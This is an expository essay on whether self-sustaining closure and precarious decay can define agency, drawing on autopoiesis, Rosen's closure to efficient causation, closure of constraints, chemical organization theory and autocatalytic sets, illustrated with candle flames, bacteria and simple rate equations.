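# Closure and Decay as Criteria for Agency in Physical and Artificial Systems

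## What the question asks

In the loosest sense that philosophers and biologists share, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. A person is an agent, and most people would say that a dog is one too and a falling stone is not. People disagree about what makes the difference and about where the line falls among simpler things.

One family of answers starts from how a structure persists. Some structures decay once the influence that formed them is gone, while others, which can be called *self-sustaining structures*, persist because their own activity re-creates the conditions it depends on. Theoretical biologists discuss much the same feature as closure, which is roughly a mutual dependence among the parts or processes of a system, where each needs others in the system to produce it or to make it work. The question is whether the difference between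 closure and decay can justify a claim that something is an agent. Work relevant to this question is spread across theoretical biology, the philosophy of goal-directed behaviour, and agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what an agent is and how one reasons.

### Four cases

When a hammer strikes a bell, the metal vibrates. The vibration loses energy to the air and to friction inside the metal, so the tone fades. Briefly laying a hand on the bell makes it quieter, and it does not grow loud again when the hand is lifted.

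A ball in a bowl is more like the bell than it seems. When someone pushes it up the side and lets go, it rolls back, overshoots a few times and settles at the bottom. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* gives the same example with a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest position wherever it started. The ball's displacement from the bottom dies away just as the bell's tone does. Its position at the bottom lasts without anything having to re-create it.

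A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to keep burning. A match melts and vaporizes the first wax. After that, as NSTA's *combustion and jumping flame* explains, the heat of the burning melts more wax and creates an air current that brings fresh oxygen to the base of the flame, so the flame continues without the match. It also recovers from small disturbances. A well-made candle usually flickers only when outside air currents disturb it, according to Discover's *The Physics of . . . Fire*. The flame steadies once they stop, but a hard enough puff puts it out for good.

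The fourth case is a bacterium such as *E. coli*. It forms when a parent cell divides, and it carries on after the separation. Like the flame, it needs a constant exchange of matter and energy with its surroundings, but it makes its own working parts, which is why *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* describes bacteria as autonomous. It also responds to trouble by changing what it does. In the 1970s the biophysicist Howard Berg followed single bacteria with a microscope whose stage moved to keep the swimming cell in view, so the stage's movements recorded the cell's path. The cells alternated between straight runs and chaotic tumbles. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026), Berg inferred that a cell keeps swimming straight while the concentration of nutrients rises and tumbles when it drops, which changes its heading.

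### Shaping input and supply

A flame keeps burning after the match that lit it is taken away, but it goes out without oxygen. So whether it persists depends on what is removed.

Two words keep the cases apart. A *shaping input* is an outside influence that starts or forms a structure: the match, the hammer blow, the hand on the ball, the parent cell. A *supply* is the energy or matter that a structure uses while it runs, such as wax and oxygen for the flame or sugar for the bacterium. *Release* means the withdrawal of the shaping input while the supply continues, and the *release test* consists in doing this and watching whether the structure persists or decays. (The bell has no separate supply, since the blow delivers all the energy that the ringing will ever have. The ball at rest needs none.)

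Experiments with candles in orbit show separately how a flame depends on its igniter and on its oxygen supply. *Candle Flames in Non-Buoyant Atmospheres*, by Dietrich, Ross and colleagues, describes tests on the Mir space station in which a hot wire lit each candle and then retracted automatically, in almost all tests after four or five seconds. The flames burned on for between just over 100 seconds and more than 45 minutes, weakening as the oxygen in the sealed chamber slowly ran down. On an earlier Space Shuttle flight, most flames lasted only 40 to 60 seconds. Those candles stood in a plastic box with less than 15 percent of its surface open to the air, whereas the wire screen used on Mir was more than 50 percent open. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the box, which restricted the oxygen supply. In their computer model, a flame in unlimited surroundings reaches a steady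 state, and lowering the oxygen fraction of the surrounding gas in a single step from 0.22 to 0.215 extinguishes it.

In orbit, the flame also lost the draught it normally creates, because hot air does not rise without gravity. Oxygen reached the flame only by diffusion, but it kept burning because it still produced heat. TU Delft's classroom demonstration *Flamecooler* removes the heat instead. A copper spiral lowered over a burning candle conducts heat away until the wax vapour falls below its ignition temperature, and the flame goes out. Fuel still rises through the spiral and can be relit above it. The match was removed long before, so the flame goes out because the spiral takes away the high temperature that the flame itself had been maintaining.

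The shaping input and the supply are sometimes the same thing. A thin layer of liquid heated from below organizes into rotating columns, called Bénard cells, above a certain temperature. The heat that starts the pattern also sustains it, so the shaping input cannot be withdrawn while the supply continues, and it is unclear how to apply the release test. Lactose poses a similar problem in *E. coli* because it both switches on the genes for digesting lactose and serves as food. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using TMG, a substitute that switches on the genes but that the cell cannot metabolize, as in *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network*.

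### Some vocabulary

An *attractor* is a state or pattern to which a system returns from a range of nearby starting points, and that range is its *basin*. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. The bottom of the bowl, the steadily burning flame and the unlit candle are all attractors. A puff of air either leaves the flame in the burning state's basin, so that it recovers, or pushes it into the unlit state's basin, so that it goes out.

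*Equilibrium* has two senses that are easily confused. In dynamics, it means a state in which the rates of change cancel, and "rest point" is a safer term for that. In thermodynamics, it means the state a system reaches once nothing flows into or out of it. The ball at the bottom of the bowl is in equilibrium in both senses. The steadily burning flame is at a rest point but very far from thermodynamic equilibrium. If each were sealed in a small box, the flame would go out and the ball would stay where it is.

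A *dissipative structure* is an ordered pattern that exists only while energy or matter flows through it. Examples include flames, hurricanes and Bénard cells. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) describe these structures as the minimal form of self-maintenance, because the pattern helps maintain the flow it depends on. A candle flame on Earth keeps the temperature above the combustion threshold, vaporizes wax and creates a draught, all of which help it keep burning.

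That circle is an example of *feedback*, in which the output of a process affects the process itself. Negative feedback opposes a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback reinforces a change and can give a system two stable states, "on" and "off", as *Modeling biological networks* (2021) shows for genes that promote their own activity.

### A model with one variable

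A single equation is enough to show both decay after release and persistence after release. Let x be the strength of some structure, for instance the loudness of a tone or the concentration of a protein, and let it change according to

dx/dt = −x + u + a·x²/(1 + x²).

The first term is decay, which speeds up as x increases. The second, u, is the outside drive and represents the shaping input. The last is self-drive, with strength a. It is weak when x is small, rises steeply as x increases, and levels off at a. The equation has no term for the supply, which is treated as constant. *Resilience of the autocatalytic feedback loop for gene regulation* (Proverbio and Giordano, 2025) studies a family of equations that includes this one. There, x is the concentration of a protein that promotes its own production, the square corresponds to protein molecules that act in pairs, and a constant background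 rate of production takes the place of u.

When a = 0, there is no self-drive. Under a steady drive, x settles at the value u. After release, it shrinks as e^(−t), so less than one percent remains after five units of time. The bell's loudness behaves this way, and so does the ball's distance from the bottom of the bowl if the bowl contains treacle, which keeps the ball from overshooting.

When a = 2.5 and u = 0, the structure is at rest where decay and self-drive balance, which is at x = 0 and at the roots of x² − 2.5x + 1 = 0, 0.5 and 2. Decay exceeds self-drive between 0 and 0.5, so x falls. Self-drive exceeds decay between 0.5 and 2, so x rises, and above 2 x falls again. The points 0 and 2 are therefore attractors, and 0.5 is an unstable rest point on the border between their basins. A structure released at 0.6 climbs to 2 and stays there, while one released at 0.4 decays to 0. The equation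 and the supply are the same in both cases; the only difference is how far the shaping input had pushed the structure before that input stopped.

A drive must be both strong enough and long enough to push a structure past the border. For a structure that starts at zero, a drive weaker than about 0.105 is never enough, however long it lasts, because x levels off below 0.22 and falls back when the drive stops. A drive of 1 is enough if it lasts a little more than half a unit of time. A match that touches the wick too briefly fails to light it for a similar reason.

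When the strength of the self-drive, a, is below 2, no amount of pushing produces a structure that outlasts complete release. Between about 1.54 and 2, the structure has two stable levels while a suitable weak drive remains, but it loses the upper one when the drive falls to zero. The lactose switch also depends on a weak remaining drive. At a certain low "maintenance" level of TMG, cells that are already on stay on and cells that are off stay off. *Network resilience* (2020) calls a switch two-way if lowering the stimulus far enough turns it back, and one-way if it may remain flipped indefinitely after the stimulus is gone. A release test therefore has to specify which shaping input it withdraws and how much of it.

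The self-drive is a fraction because a simple self-drive of a·x would make the equation after release dx/dt = (a − 1)x, and the structure would fade to nothing or grow without limit (or, at exactly a = 1, stay wherever it was left). As *Network resilience* also notes, feedback alone does not give two stable states; the circuit needs some nonlinearity. The fraction levels off as x grows, which stops the growth, and its x² term creates the threshold. With x in place of x² in the fraction, any self-drive above 1 would carry even the smallest seed up to a lasting level.

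Models with more than one variable can also have such a threshold. In *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010) simulated three interlocking chemical cycles that make all their own catalysts from three raw materials, whose concentrations were held constant. The catalysts decay, so the system has to keep replacing them. Seeded with one catalyst at a concentration of at least 0.135 (in arbitrary units), the system built up the others and sustained itself. With less, every reaction eventually stopped. When the catalysts decayed faster, the minimum seed rose to 11.46. The final state was the same whichever substance served as the seed, provided there was enough of it, so that state shows only that the system had crossed the threshold, not how it started.

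An electronic latch behaves in the same way. It consists of two switching elements wired so that the output of each holds the other in place. A brief pulse sets it, and it stays set after the pulse ends, as long as the power is on. *Glucose-Induced Transcriptional Hysteresis* uses a close relative, the Schmitt trigger, as the classic example of a device whose state depends on its history. The ball can also behave this way if the bowl is filled with treacle and has two hollows, at 0 and 2, with a ridge between them at 0.5. For a suitable choice of slopes, the ball's position obeys the equation above exactly. If the ball is pushed over the ridge, it stays in the far hollow after it is released, though it uses no supply and re-creates nothing. The term that represents self-drive in the flame represents only the shape of the bowl here, yet the curve of x against time is identical. Persistence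 after release is therefore a fact about behaviour, and a claim of closure needs further evidence about what produces that behaviour.

### Two claims

In 1790 Immanuel Kant described an organism as cause and effect of itself, a whole whose parts produce one another, and contrasted it with a machine. The cyberneticists of the 1940s explained goal-seeking by feedback, without appealing to conscious intention or a designer. Critics cited by Mossio and colleagues object that this account cannot distinguish goal-directed systems from physical ones that merely tend towards equilibrium, such as the ball. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced *autopoiesis*, or self-production, as the mark of the living, and Varela later equated autonomy with organizational closure. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* quotes his definition, in which processes depend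 on each other recursively for their own generation and together make up a recognizable unity. Others have since tried to define agents in formal or physical terms. Stuart Kauffman, in Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, requires an autonomous agent to reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, and report that researchers have not agreed on the threshold at which a self-organizing or goal-directed system becomes an agent.

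Self-sustaining closure might be *sufficient* for agency, meaning that anything that re-creates the conditions for its own activity is an agent. It might also be *necessary*, meaning that nothing is an agent unless it does this. These claims need separate examination because either could be true without the other.

The flame is the obvious problem for sufficiency. *Living systems* observes that nobody says a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. Yet Mossio and colleagues hold that flames do have closure, and even that closure gives a system a standard of its own, since the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. They deny, however, that the parts of a flame have functions. A defender of sufficiency can accept the flame as a very minimal agent, or can tighten the definition of closure to exclude it. López-Díaz and Gershenson instead reject the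 simpler test behind the claim. They say persistence and return to an attractor are "too permissive as sufficient conditions", because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all meet them.

Some things pursue goals without producing or repairing themselves, which is a problem for the claim that closure is necessary for agency. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees and a chess program plays to win, but neither makes its own parts. Someone who thinks closure is necessary will answer that these goals belong to the designer or the user. That may be right, but it needs an argument that does not already define agency in terms of closure, since otherwise the claim is true only by stipulation.

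## What closure means

Whether closure is sufficient or necessary for agency depends on how closure is defined, and according to Mossio's *Closure, causal* (2013), biologists have not agreed on a single definition. The word comes from algebra. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are closed under addition, because the sum of any two of them is another, but not under subtraction, because 3 − 5 is not one of them. Francisco Varela applied this idea to living things by saying that a system has closure if the results of its operations remain within it. Definitions differ mainly in what has to remain within the system.

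### Autopoiesis and operational closure

A living cell makes the molecules of its own membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together to continue making them. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of arrangement autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components must both regenerate the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a unit. A crystal has a sharp boundary, but its atoms do not make one another, so it is not autopoietic.

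Autopoiesis differs from returning to an attractor. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) contrast it with the framework of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described fixed components whose states change. In an autopoietic system, the components themselves come and go. A cell keeps replacing its molecules, whereas the ball in the bowl remains the same ball and only changes position. Bich and Arnellos conclude that autopoiesis can occur only where things turn into other things, as molecules do.

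Operational closure, which Varela also called organizational closure, is broader than autopoiesis because the processes that depend on each other need not produce molecules. Varela counted the nervous system as operationally closed, since the activity of neurons leads to further activity of neurons. As Mossio explains, Varela held that every autonomous system is operationally closed and that living systems are the subclass whose closure takes the chemical form, autopoiesis. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on embodied cognition, defines a network as operationally closed if each process in it enables at least one other process in the network and is enabled by at least one other.

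The water cycle seems to meet this condition. Evaporation forms clouds, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, and rivers refill the sea from which water evaporates. (The sun is outside the network because nothing in the cycle helps it shine.) In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) criticise the theory of autopoiesis more generally for not specifying which constituents take part in closure or how closure relates to the flow of matter and energy. "Closure" might then mean only a chain of changes that returns to its starting point. They look for a more specific account in the work of Robert Rosen.

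### Closure to efficient causation

Rosen, a theoretical biologist, revived Aristotle's distinction between the material that becomes something and whatever brings the change about. When an enzyme turns substance A into substance B, A is the *material cause* of B and the enzyme is the *efficient cause*. Rosen wrote this as f: A → B, where f is the enzyme.

The enzymes f do not last, so something has to make more of them. Call it Φ. But Φ does not last either, so something has to make more Φ, and this regress could seemingly go on forever. Rosen ended it with a loop of three steps. In metabolism, f turns A into B. In repair, Φ turns B into f. In replication, his term for replacing Φ rather than copying DNA, B brings about the production of Φ from f. Each efficient cause is now made by something inside the system, and only the material A has to come from outside.

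A system is *closed to efficient causation* if it produces all of its own efficient causes. In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen claimed that a material system is an organism if and only if it meets this condition. This is a stronger claim than Varela's view that operational closure is necessary but not sufficient for life.

Rosen's loop is hard to find in an actual cell. It is not obvious which molecules correspond to Φ, or how B could cause anything to be produced. The biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr therefore replaced metabolism and repair with fabrication and assembly. A cell first fabricates components, such as chains of amino acids, and then assembles them into working machinery. López-Díaz and Gershenson build on these *(F, A)-systems* because the systems also represent instructions separately. The cell's machinery makes all the efficient causes, but it works from gene sequences that can change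 while the machinery stays the same, so the same ribosomes can make different proteins. Hofmeyr describes such a system as closed to efficient causation and open to formal causation, where the formal cause is the pattern or instruction that determines which product results.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio keep Rosen's idea but replace "efficient cause" with something that an experimenter could try to identify. Take a process in which A becomes B, and something else, C, that may influence it. C is a constraint on the process at a timescale τ if and only if it meets two conditions:

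1. At τ, the process with C differs from the process without C, as far as B is concerned.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference remain unchanged through the process at τ.

An enzyme that digests lactose meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction that would otherwise be too slow to matter to the cell, and it is unchanged at the end. The timescale τ is roughly the time it takes to digest a given quantity of lactose, however long the digestion as a whole goes on. On a shorter timescale the enzyme changes as it binds and releases the lactose, and on a much longer one it breaks down. Blood vessels are a constraint on oxygen transport for the same reasons. They carry oxygen close to every cell, where otherwise it could only diffuse, and their shape stays the same while the blood passes through.

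A constraint channels matter and energy without supplying any. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which seems to give the blood its energy of motion. The energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which each beat partly uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which converts that energy into motion and is nearly unchanged after each beat. Whether something is a constraint also depends on the process being considered. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, is not a constraint on a reaction that uses its energy, because the reaction consumes it. But it is a constraint on the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, because the transfer as a whole leaves ATP unchanged.

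Constraints wear out, and one constraint may help to replace another. C₁ *depends on* C₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces the aspects of C₁ required for it to act as a constraint. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the particles that build proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries the sequence they follow. Building the enzyme uses up amino acids but not the ribosome or the messenger RNA. In an ordinary chain of reactions, where one enzyme makes the raw material for a second enzyme's reaction, the second reaction depends on the first, but neither enzyme helps to make the other.

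A set of constraints has closure when each of them depends directly on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. Strictly, it must also be impossible to split the set into two closed sets.

Montévil and Mossio require the dependence between constraints to be direct, which excludes looser kinds of mutual benefit. Several constraints may act on a protein in succession, but its final shape depends directly only on the last, such as the proteins that finish the folding. Messenger RNA contributes to the shape indirectly, but it directly affects how many copies the cell makes. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone depends on everyone else, but other activities come between the hunting and the upkeep of the group, so Montévil and Mossio would not count the group as one closed system.

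RNA polymerase and ribosomes are a small example of closure in the cell. RNA polymerase is the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, some of which becomes the main material of ribosomes. Ribosomes build the protein chains that make up RNA polymerase. Each one channels a process that renews the other, and each survives many rounds of that process. A real cell needs many other parts, including the DNA that RNA polymerase reads and the enzymes that copy and repair that DNA, but these belong to the same network of dependence.

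Closure also needs processes of different speeds. An enzyme usually speeds up a reaction that is much faster than the production of the enzyme itself. But cells make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase quickly compared with the hardening of bone, which the enzyme controls. Montévil and Mossio hold that every closed set includes both arrangements. A loop of dependencies leads back to the timescale on which it began, so its steps cannot all go from faster processes to slower ones.

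Bich (2024) defends this approach but, in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, considers closure of constraints too narrow, because it concerns the production and replacement of parts and leaves out how living systems control their own behaviour.

### Closed sets of molecules

Chemical organization theory, a mathematical theory of reaction networks, uses "closed" in a weaker sense, similar to the one in algebra. It starts from a list of the possible kinds of molecule and the reactions among them. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio's *Chemical organization theory* defines a set of molecules as closed if reactions among its members produce only members. Reactions in a closed set therefore cannot add a new kind of molecule, though existing kinds may still disappear.

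The theory has a separate property for persistence. A set is *self-maintaining* if all the reactions among its members could run at the same time without a net loss of any member. Formally, let v be a list of reaction rates, and let S be a table of how many molecules of each kind every reaction adds or removes. The set is self-maintaining if some v, with a positive rate for every reaction that the set makes possible, gives Sv ≥ 0 for every molecule in the set. A set that is both closed and self-maintaining is an *organization*.

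A set of molecules can be closed without being self-maintaining, or the reverse. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio give an example with four molecules, in which a is a permanent catalyst and b, c and d all decay. The set {b, c, d} is closed but not self-maintaining, because the only reaction that produces d needs a. The set {a, b, d} is self-maintaining but not closed, because b and d react to form c. Six of the sixteen possible sets are organizations, meaning they are both closed and self-maintaining.

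It is not enough that some reaction produces each molecule that another uses up. Suppose that a and b turn into each other and that both decay. Each has a source, but if one adds up the net changes in a and b, the conversions cancel and only the two losses to decay remain. Both eventually vanish. (Terms vary here. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio call the weaker condition "self-maintaining" and the stronger one "mass-maintaining", while *Synergy and Complementarity* (2026) has "semi-self-maintaining" and "self-maintaining" for the same two, and the second usage is the one followed here.)

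### Two substances that make each other

A slightly larger system can be worked through completely. A food molecule f flows in at a steady rate, and two other molecules, x and y, each help to turn food into the other:

x + f → x + y

y + f → y + x

In addition, x and y decay. The set {f, x, y} is closed, since nothing else ever appears. To see whether it is self-maintaining, let f flow in at rate 2 and let the two reactions and the two decays each run at rate 1. The net changes are then:

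- f: 2 − 1 − 1 = 0
- x: 1 − 1 = 0
- y: 1 − 1 = 0

Nothing in the set is depleted, so the set is an organization. The food alone, {f}, is also an organization. It corresponds to the unlit candle, where all the supply is present but nothing happens without some x or y to start with.

Without the second reaction, the set {f, x, y} is still closed, because removing a reaction cannot introduce a new molecule. But nothing makes x any more, so x can only decay. Once x is gone, nothing makes y either, so y decays too.

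Deleting a reaction changes the diagram, but the structure can also die out while the diagram stays the same. Restore the second reaction and hold the amount of f constant. Let each unit of x make y at rate k, let each unit of y make x at the same rate, and let both decay at rate d. Then

dx/dt = k·y − d·x and dy/dt = k·x − d·y.

Adding the two equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − d)·(x + y).

The total therefore grows if k is greater than d and shrinks if k is smaller. (Any difference between x and y disappears at rate k + d, so the two soon become nearly equal.) With k = 2 and d = 1, the total doubles about every 0.7 units of time. With k = 0.5 and d = 1, it halves about every 1.4 units. Although x still makes y and y still makes x, both die out because each molecule makes, on average, fewer than one new molecule before it decays.

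The set {f, x, y} counts as an organization in both cases because the definition requires only that *some* suitable rates exist, not that the actual chemistry can reach them. With k = 0.5, equal amounts of x and y always decay twice as fast as they are made. Failing the test, however, rules out a steady state with every member of the set present, because the rates in such a state would satisfy the definition.

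The unlimited growth at k = 2 comes from holding f constant. If f instead arrives at rate 2 and only the two reactions remove it, the structure uses f faster as it grows. Since k is proportional to the amount of f, k falls until it equals d. Then x and y both equal 1, and the rates match those in the balance above.

A closed diagram does not guarantee persistence, and even self-maintenance, the stronger property, needs careful interpretation. *The Complexity-Stability Debate, Chemical Organization Theory, and the Identification of Non-Classical Structures* (2019) gives two examples. One set in a small network maintains itself only when one reaction runs at least as fast as another. A second set contains a single substance that does not react, so it is trivially an organization because no reaction uses the substance up. A jar of inert gas would qualify for the same reason, even though the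 gas does not re-create anything.

### Autocatalytic sets

Stuart Kauffman proposed that life may have begun with sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel made this idea precise. A group of reactions is an *autocatalytic set* relative to a given food set if each reaction has at least one catalyst that is in the food set or that the group produces, and if the group can build all of its reactants from the food set, step by step.

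Hordijk and Steel also devised an algorithm that finds such sets by pruning. It starts with every reaction in the network and works out which molecules the reactions could make from the food, ignoring catalysts. It then deletes every reaction that has no catalyst among those molecules or lacks a reactant. It repeats both steps until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining reactions form the largest autocatalytic set in the network. If no reactions remain, the network has no autocatalytic set.

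Suppose the food consists of p and q, and there are four reactions:

- p + q → r, with s as catalyst
- p + r → s, with r as catalyst
- q + r → t, with w as catalyst
- p + t → u, with r as catalyst

No reaction makes w, so we remove the third reaction. Nothing then makes t, so we remove the fourth too. The first two remain because r and s help make each other. The first r has to form slowly without its catalyst, which the definition allows.

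The system with x and y also survives the pruning if we treat x as the catalyst for turning f into y, and y as the catalyst for turning f into x. The algorithm ignores rates and decay, so it keeps the system even at k = 0.5, where the system dies out in practice. An autocatalytic set therefore shows how a network could build itself up, but not whether it would last.

*Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) compares these sets with chemical organizations, which are similar but not the same. In one example, six reactions can all run at the same rate without a net loss of any substance, so their molecules form an organization. But the food alone produces nothing new, so the network could continue if it were already running but could not start from its food. The pruning is quick even for large networks, whereas deciding whether a network contains any non-empty organization is NP-complete, which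 means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Closed and open at once

In thermodynamics, a closed system exchanges no matter with its surroundings. None of the definitions above requires this kind of closure, and a cell that had it would soon die. In the example with x and y, the set is closed because no new kind of molecule appears, but the food, f, has to keep flowing in. If the inflow stops, f can only be used up, and the set is no longer self-maintaining.

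For Rosen and for Montévil and Mossio, a closed system can still be open to matter and energy. RNA polymerase and ribosomes form a closed loop of constraints, but they channel a flow of amino acids and energy, and the cell must obtain these, or the means to make them, from outside. In Rosen's terms, an organism is closed to efficient causation and open to material causation. Bich and Arnellos find the same pairing in Maturana and Varela, for whom a living system's organization is closed while its structure is open.

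Closure depends on openness, because the constraints need a flow of energy to last. Kauffman describes this connection as a cycle of work and constraints. He defines work as a release of energy that something channels in a few directions. In a car engine, the cylinder channels the energy by making the burning gas push a piston instead of expanding in every direction. The gas does not build the cylinder, but a cell uses part of the work that its constraints make possible to rebuild those constraints, which takes a continual supply of energy.

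A system with closure can still rely on things it does not make. Bacteria in a flask rely on the glass to hold the broth, and the glass is a constraint that they do nothing to maintain. Montévil and Mossio give an example with five constraints, three of which depend on one another. A fourth helps to maintain those three but does not depend on them, and a fifth depends on them but does not help to maintain them. Only the first three make up the closed system, and the other two belong to its environment.

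### Whether closure depends on the description

Critics of the account argue that nothing in a physical system settles how to count or connect its constraints. An investigator can describe two constraints as one, or one as two, or connect them differently. The critics claim that even a candle flame has closure when analyzed more closely. If so, whether a system has closure would depend as much on the investigator's description as on the system, and so would any claim of agency based on closure.

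Montévil and Mossio's paper gives the objection some support. They allow an investigator to treat the many proteins that help with folding as a single constraint. They also accept that every actual description of closure in a living system is incomplete, and they propose attributing closure only to the largest closed set in the available description. A better description could therefore change which system counts as closed.

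The flame is a less convincing case than it first appears. One might count its hot zone and its draught as two constraints, since the heat drives the draught and the draught brings the oxygen that keeps the zone hot. But the hot zone loses heat to the wax, and the burning replaces it. Montévil and Mossio explicitly say that a loss does not count as conservation just because another process makes up for it, so the hot zone fails their second condition. The draught, for its part, is dispensable in at least some conditions, since the candles on Mir burned without one. (Mossio and colleagues still credited flames with closure in 2009, so part of the disagreement comes from a change of definition.)

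The water cycle is the standard test case. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that a circular arrangement does not by itself make a system self-determining. The system has to constrain itself, and they say the water cycle does not. Clouds turn into rain and rain turns into rivers, but a cloud does not channel the making of a river while remaining a cloud. What channels the water, such as the shape of the ground, is external to the cycle, as is the sunlight that drives it. So the cycle consists of processes, while in a cell the constraints maintain one another. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) makes the same distinction, listing candles, tornadoes, Bénard cells and the water cycle as systems that have closure of processes but not necessarily closure of constraints. But it also treats constraints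 as processes, which makes closure of constraints a special case of closure of processes rather than a separate kind of causation.

This reply works for the schoolbook water cycle, but it assumes the ground is fixed. Over a long enough time, water shapes the ground. In a river valley, the slopes direct rain into the channel, and that water cuts the channel deeper. The river also undercuts the slopes and keeps them steep. During a single flood, the slopes and the channel both keep their shape almost perfectly, and each guides a process that slightly renews the other, which looks much like closure. Over ten thousand years neither keeps its shape, so the channel cannot count as a constraint on the making of the slopes, and there is no closure. Montévil and Mossio can insist on the longer timescale, because a constraint has to remain unchanged for as long as the process it guides takes. But someone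 still has to decide whether that process is the erosion from one flood or the formation of the whole valley.

López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that closure is always a hypothesis about a particular phenomenon at a particular scale. They propose to test it in six steps:

1. Specify the phenomenon, the spatial scale, the period of time, the variables to observe and the supposed boundary of the system.
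2. Separate the constraints from the faster processes that they channel, and estimate how long each constraint acts, how fast it decays and how long its replacement takes.
3. Draw a graph of which items produce, maintain, repair or modify which others, and include everything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb each supposed constraint and see whether the phenomenon changes as the graph predicts. Use controls for general damage, for common causes and for interventions that affect more than their target.
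5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way around it. The claim of closure becomes weaker if the system can do without the constraint or if the experimenter or a host organism supplies it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries, timescales and ways of dividing the system into parts.

The result is a "closure evidence profile" that gives each constraint three values between 0 and 1, for how strongly the evidence suggests that it matters to the phenomenon, that the system regenerates it, and that nothing outside the system keeps supplying it. López-Díaz and Gershenson advise against combining these values into a single score. If the results depend heavily on the choice of boundary, timescale or level of detail, the investigator has to return to the first step.

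This procedure would probably give a mixed result for the valley. If someone filled in part of the channel, the next floods might well cut it open again, which would count in favour of closure at the fifth step. The sixth step would count against it, because the closure visible in one flood disappears over millennia. The loop of RNA polymerase and ribosomes should do better. A ribosome takes minutes at most to build a protein chain and lasts far longer, so a modest change in the chosen timescale makes no difference. Counting the proteins that help with folding separately or together also makes little difference, since the polymerase and the ribosomes still depend on each other.

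This answers much of the objection. A verdict can depend on a description without being arbitrary, because once an investigator has fixed the phenomenon and the scale, experiments can test whether blocking one constraint stops the renewal of another. A verdict that holds under many descriptions is also better evidence about the system than one that holds under a single description. But the workflow does not determine which phenomenon to study or which alternative descriptions are reasonable enough to try. Two investigators who start with different phenomena could both get stable results and draw the boundary of the closed system in different places. López-Díaz and Gershenson present their measures as a first step, not a complete experimental programme.

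## What decay adds to closure

A system whose parts never wore out would have little need for closure. If enzymes lasted forever, a cell could make one set and never replace it. A rock comes close to this. It persists because almost nothing happens to it, and it does nothing to delay the frost damage that eventually breaks it up. A cell, by contrast, has to keep replacing what it loses. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes Mark Bickhard's account of autonomy, which for the same reason singles out dissipative structures such as a candle flame.

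The substances x and y make each other out of food. If they do not decay, they remain when the food stops, and the reactions resume when it returns. If they do decay, both disappear during a long enough interruption, and food alone cannot restart the reactions.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, draws the same contrast between a bacterium and the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts and runs on electricity itself, so its operation depends, in a weak sense, on its own success. Backup generators could power it for only a limited time during a blackout. But its copper wires and silicon transistors do not fall apart when the current stops, and it can resume working when the current returns. A living cell needs its metabolism to repair its enzymes and membrane, so its parts depend on the cell's activity to continue existing, as well as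 to continue working.

Nave criticizes the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that anything that persists can be described as avoiding states that would be surprising for it. She objects that this reduces autonomy to a stability that people share with pendulums. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) also concludes that the principle, as it stands, is in tension with the theory of autopoiesis.

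### What precariousness requires

Autopoiesis later gave rise to *enactivism*, an approach to cognition that ties the mind to the self-maintenance of living bodies. Enactivists make decay part of their definition of autonomy. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* quotes a definition in which an autonomous system consists of processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious circumstances".

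A process in a closed network is *precarious* if it would stop or run down without the support of the other processes, even though the surroundings stayed the same. Likewise, a part such as an enzyme is precarious if it would disintegrate. The network as a whole has precariousness when this holds for the processes or parts that make it up. For a part whose amount is x, let

dx/dt = k·y − d·x + s,

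where y is the amount of whatever else in the system makes x, d is the rate of decay, and s is the rate at which the surroundings deliver x ready-made. Without y, x drifts towards s/d. So x is precarious if d is greater than zero and s/d is too small for x to do its job. A part can fail this condition because it hardly decays, like the glass of a culture flask, or because the surroundings keep replacing it, like a vitamin that an animal gets from its food. Waiting time matters as well, since a part with a very small d will look perfectly stable to anyone who watches only briefly.

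A cell constantly loses protein molecules, but the cell as a whole does not decay as long as it replaces them. It decays when replacement falls behind, as x and y do when k is smaller than d. Boiling water kills a cell by destroying its parts faster than any activity could restore them. Only the first two cases bear on precariousness, because things that are not precarious, such as rocks, can also be destroyed from outside.

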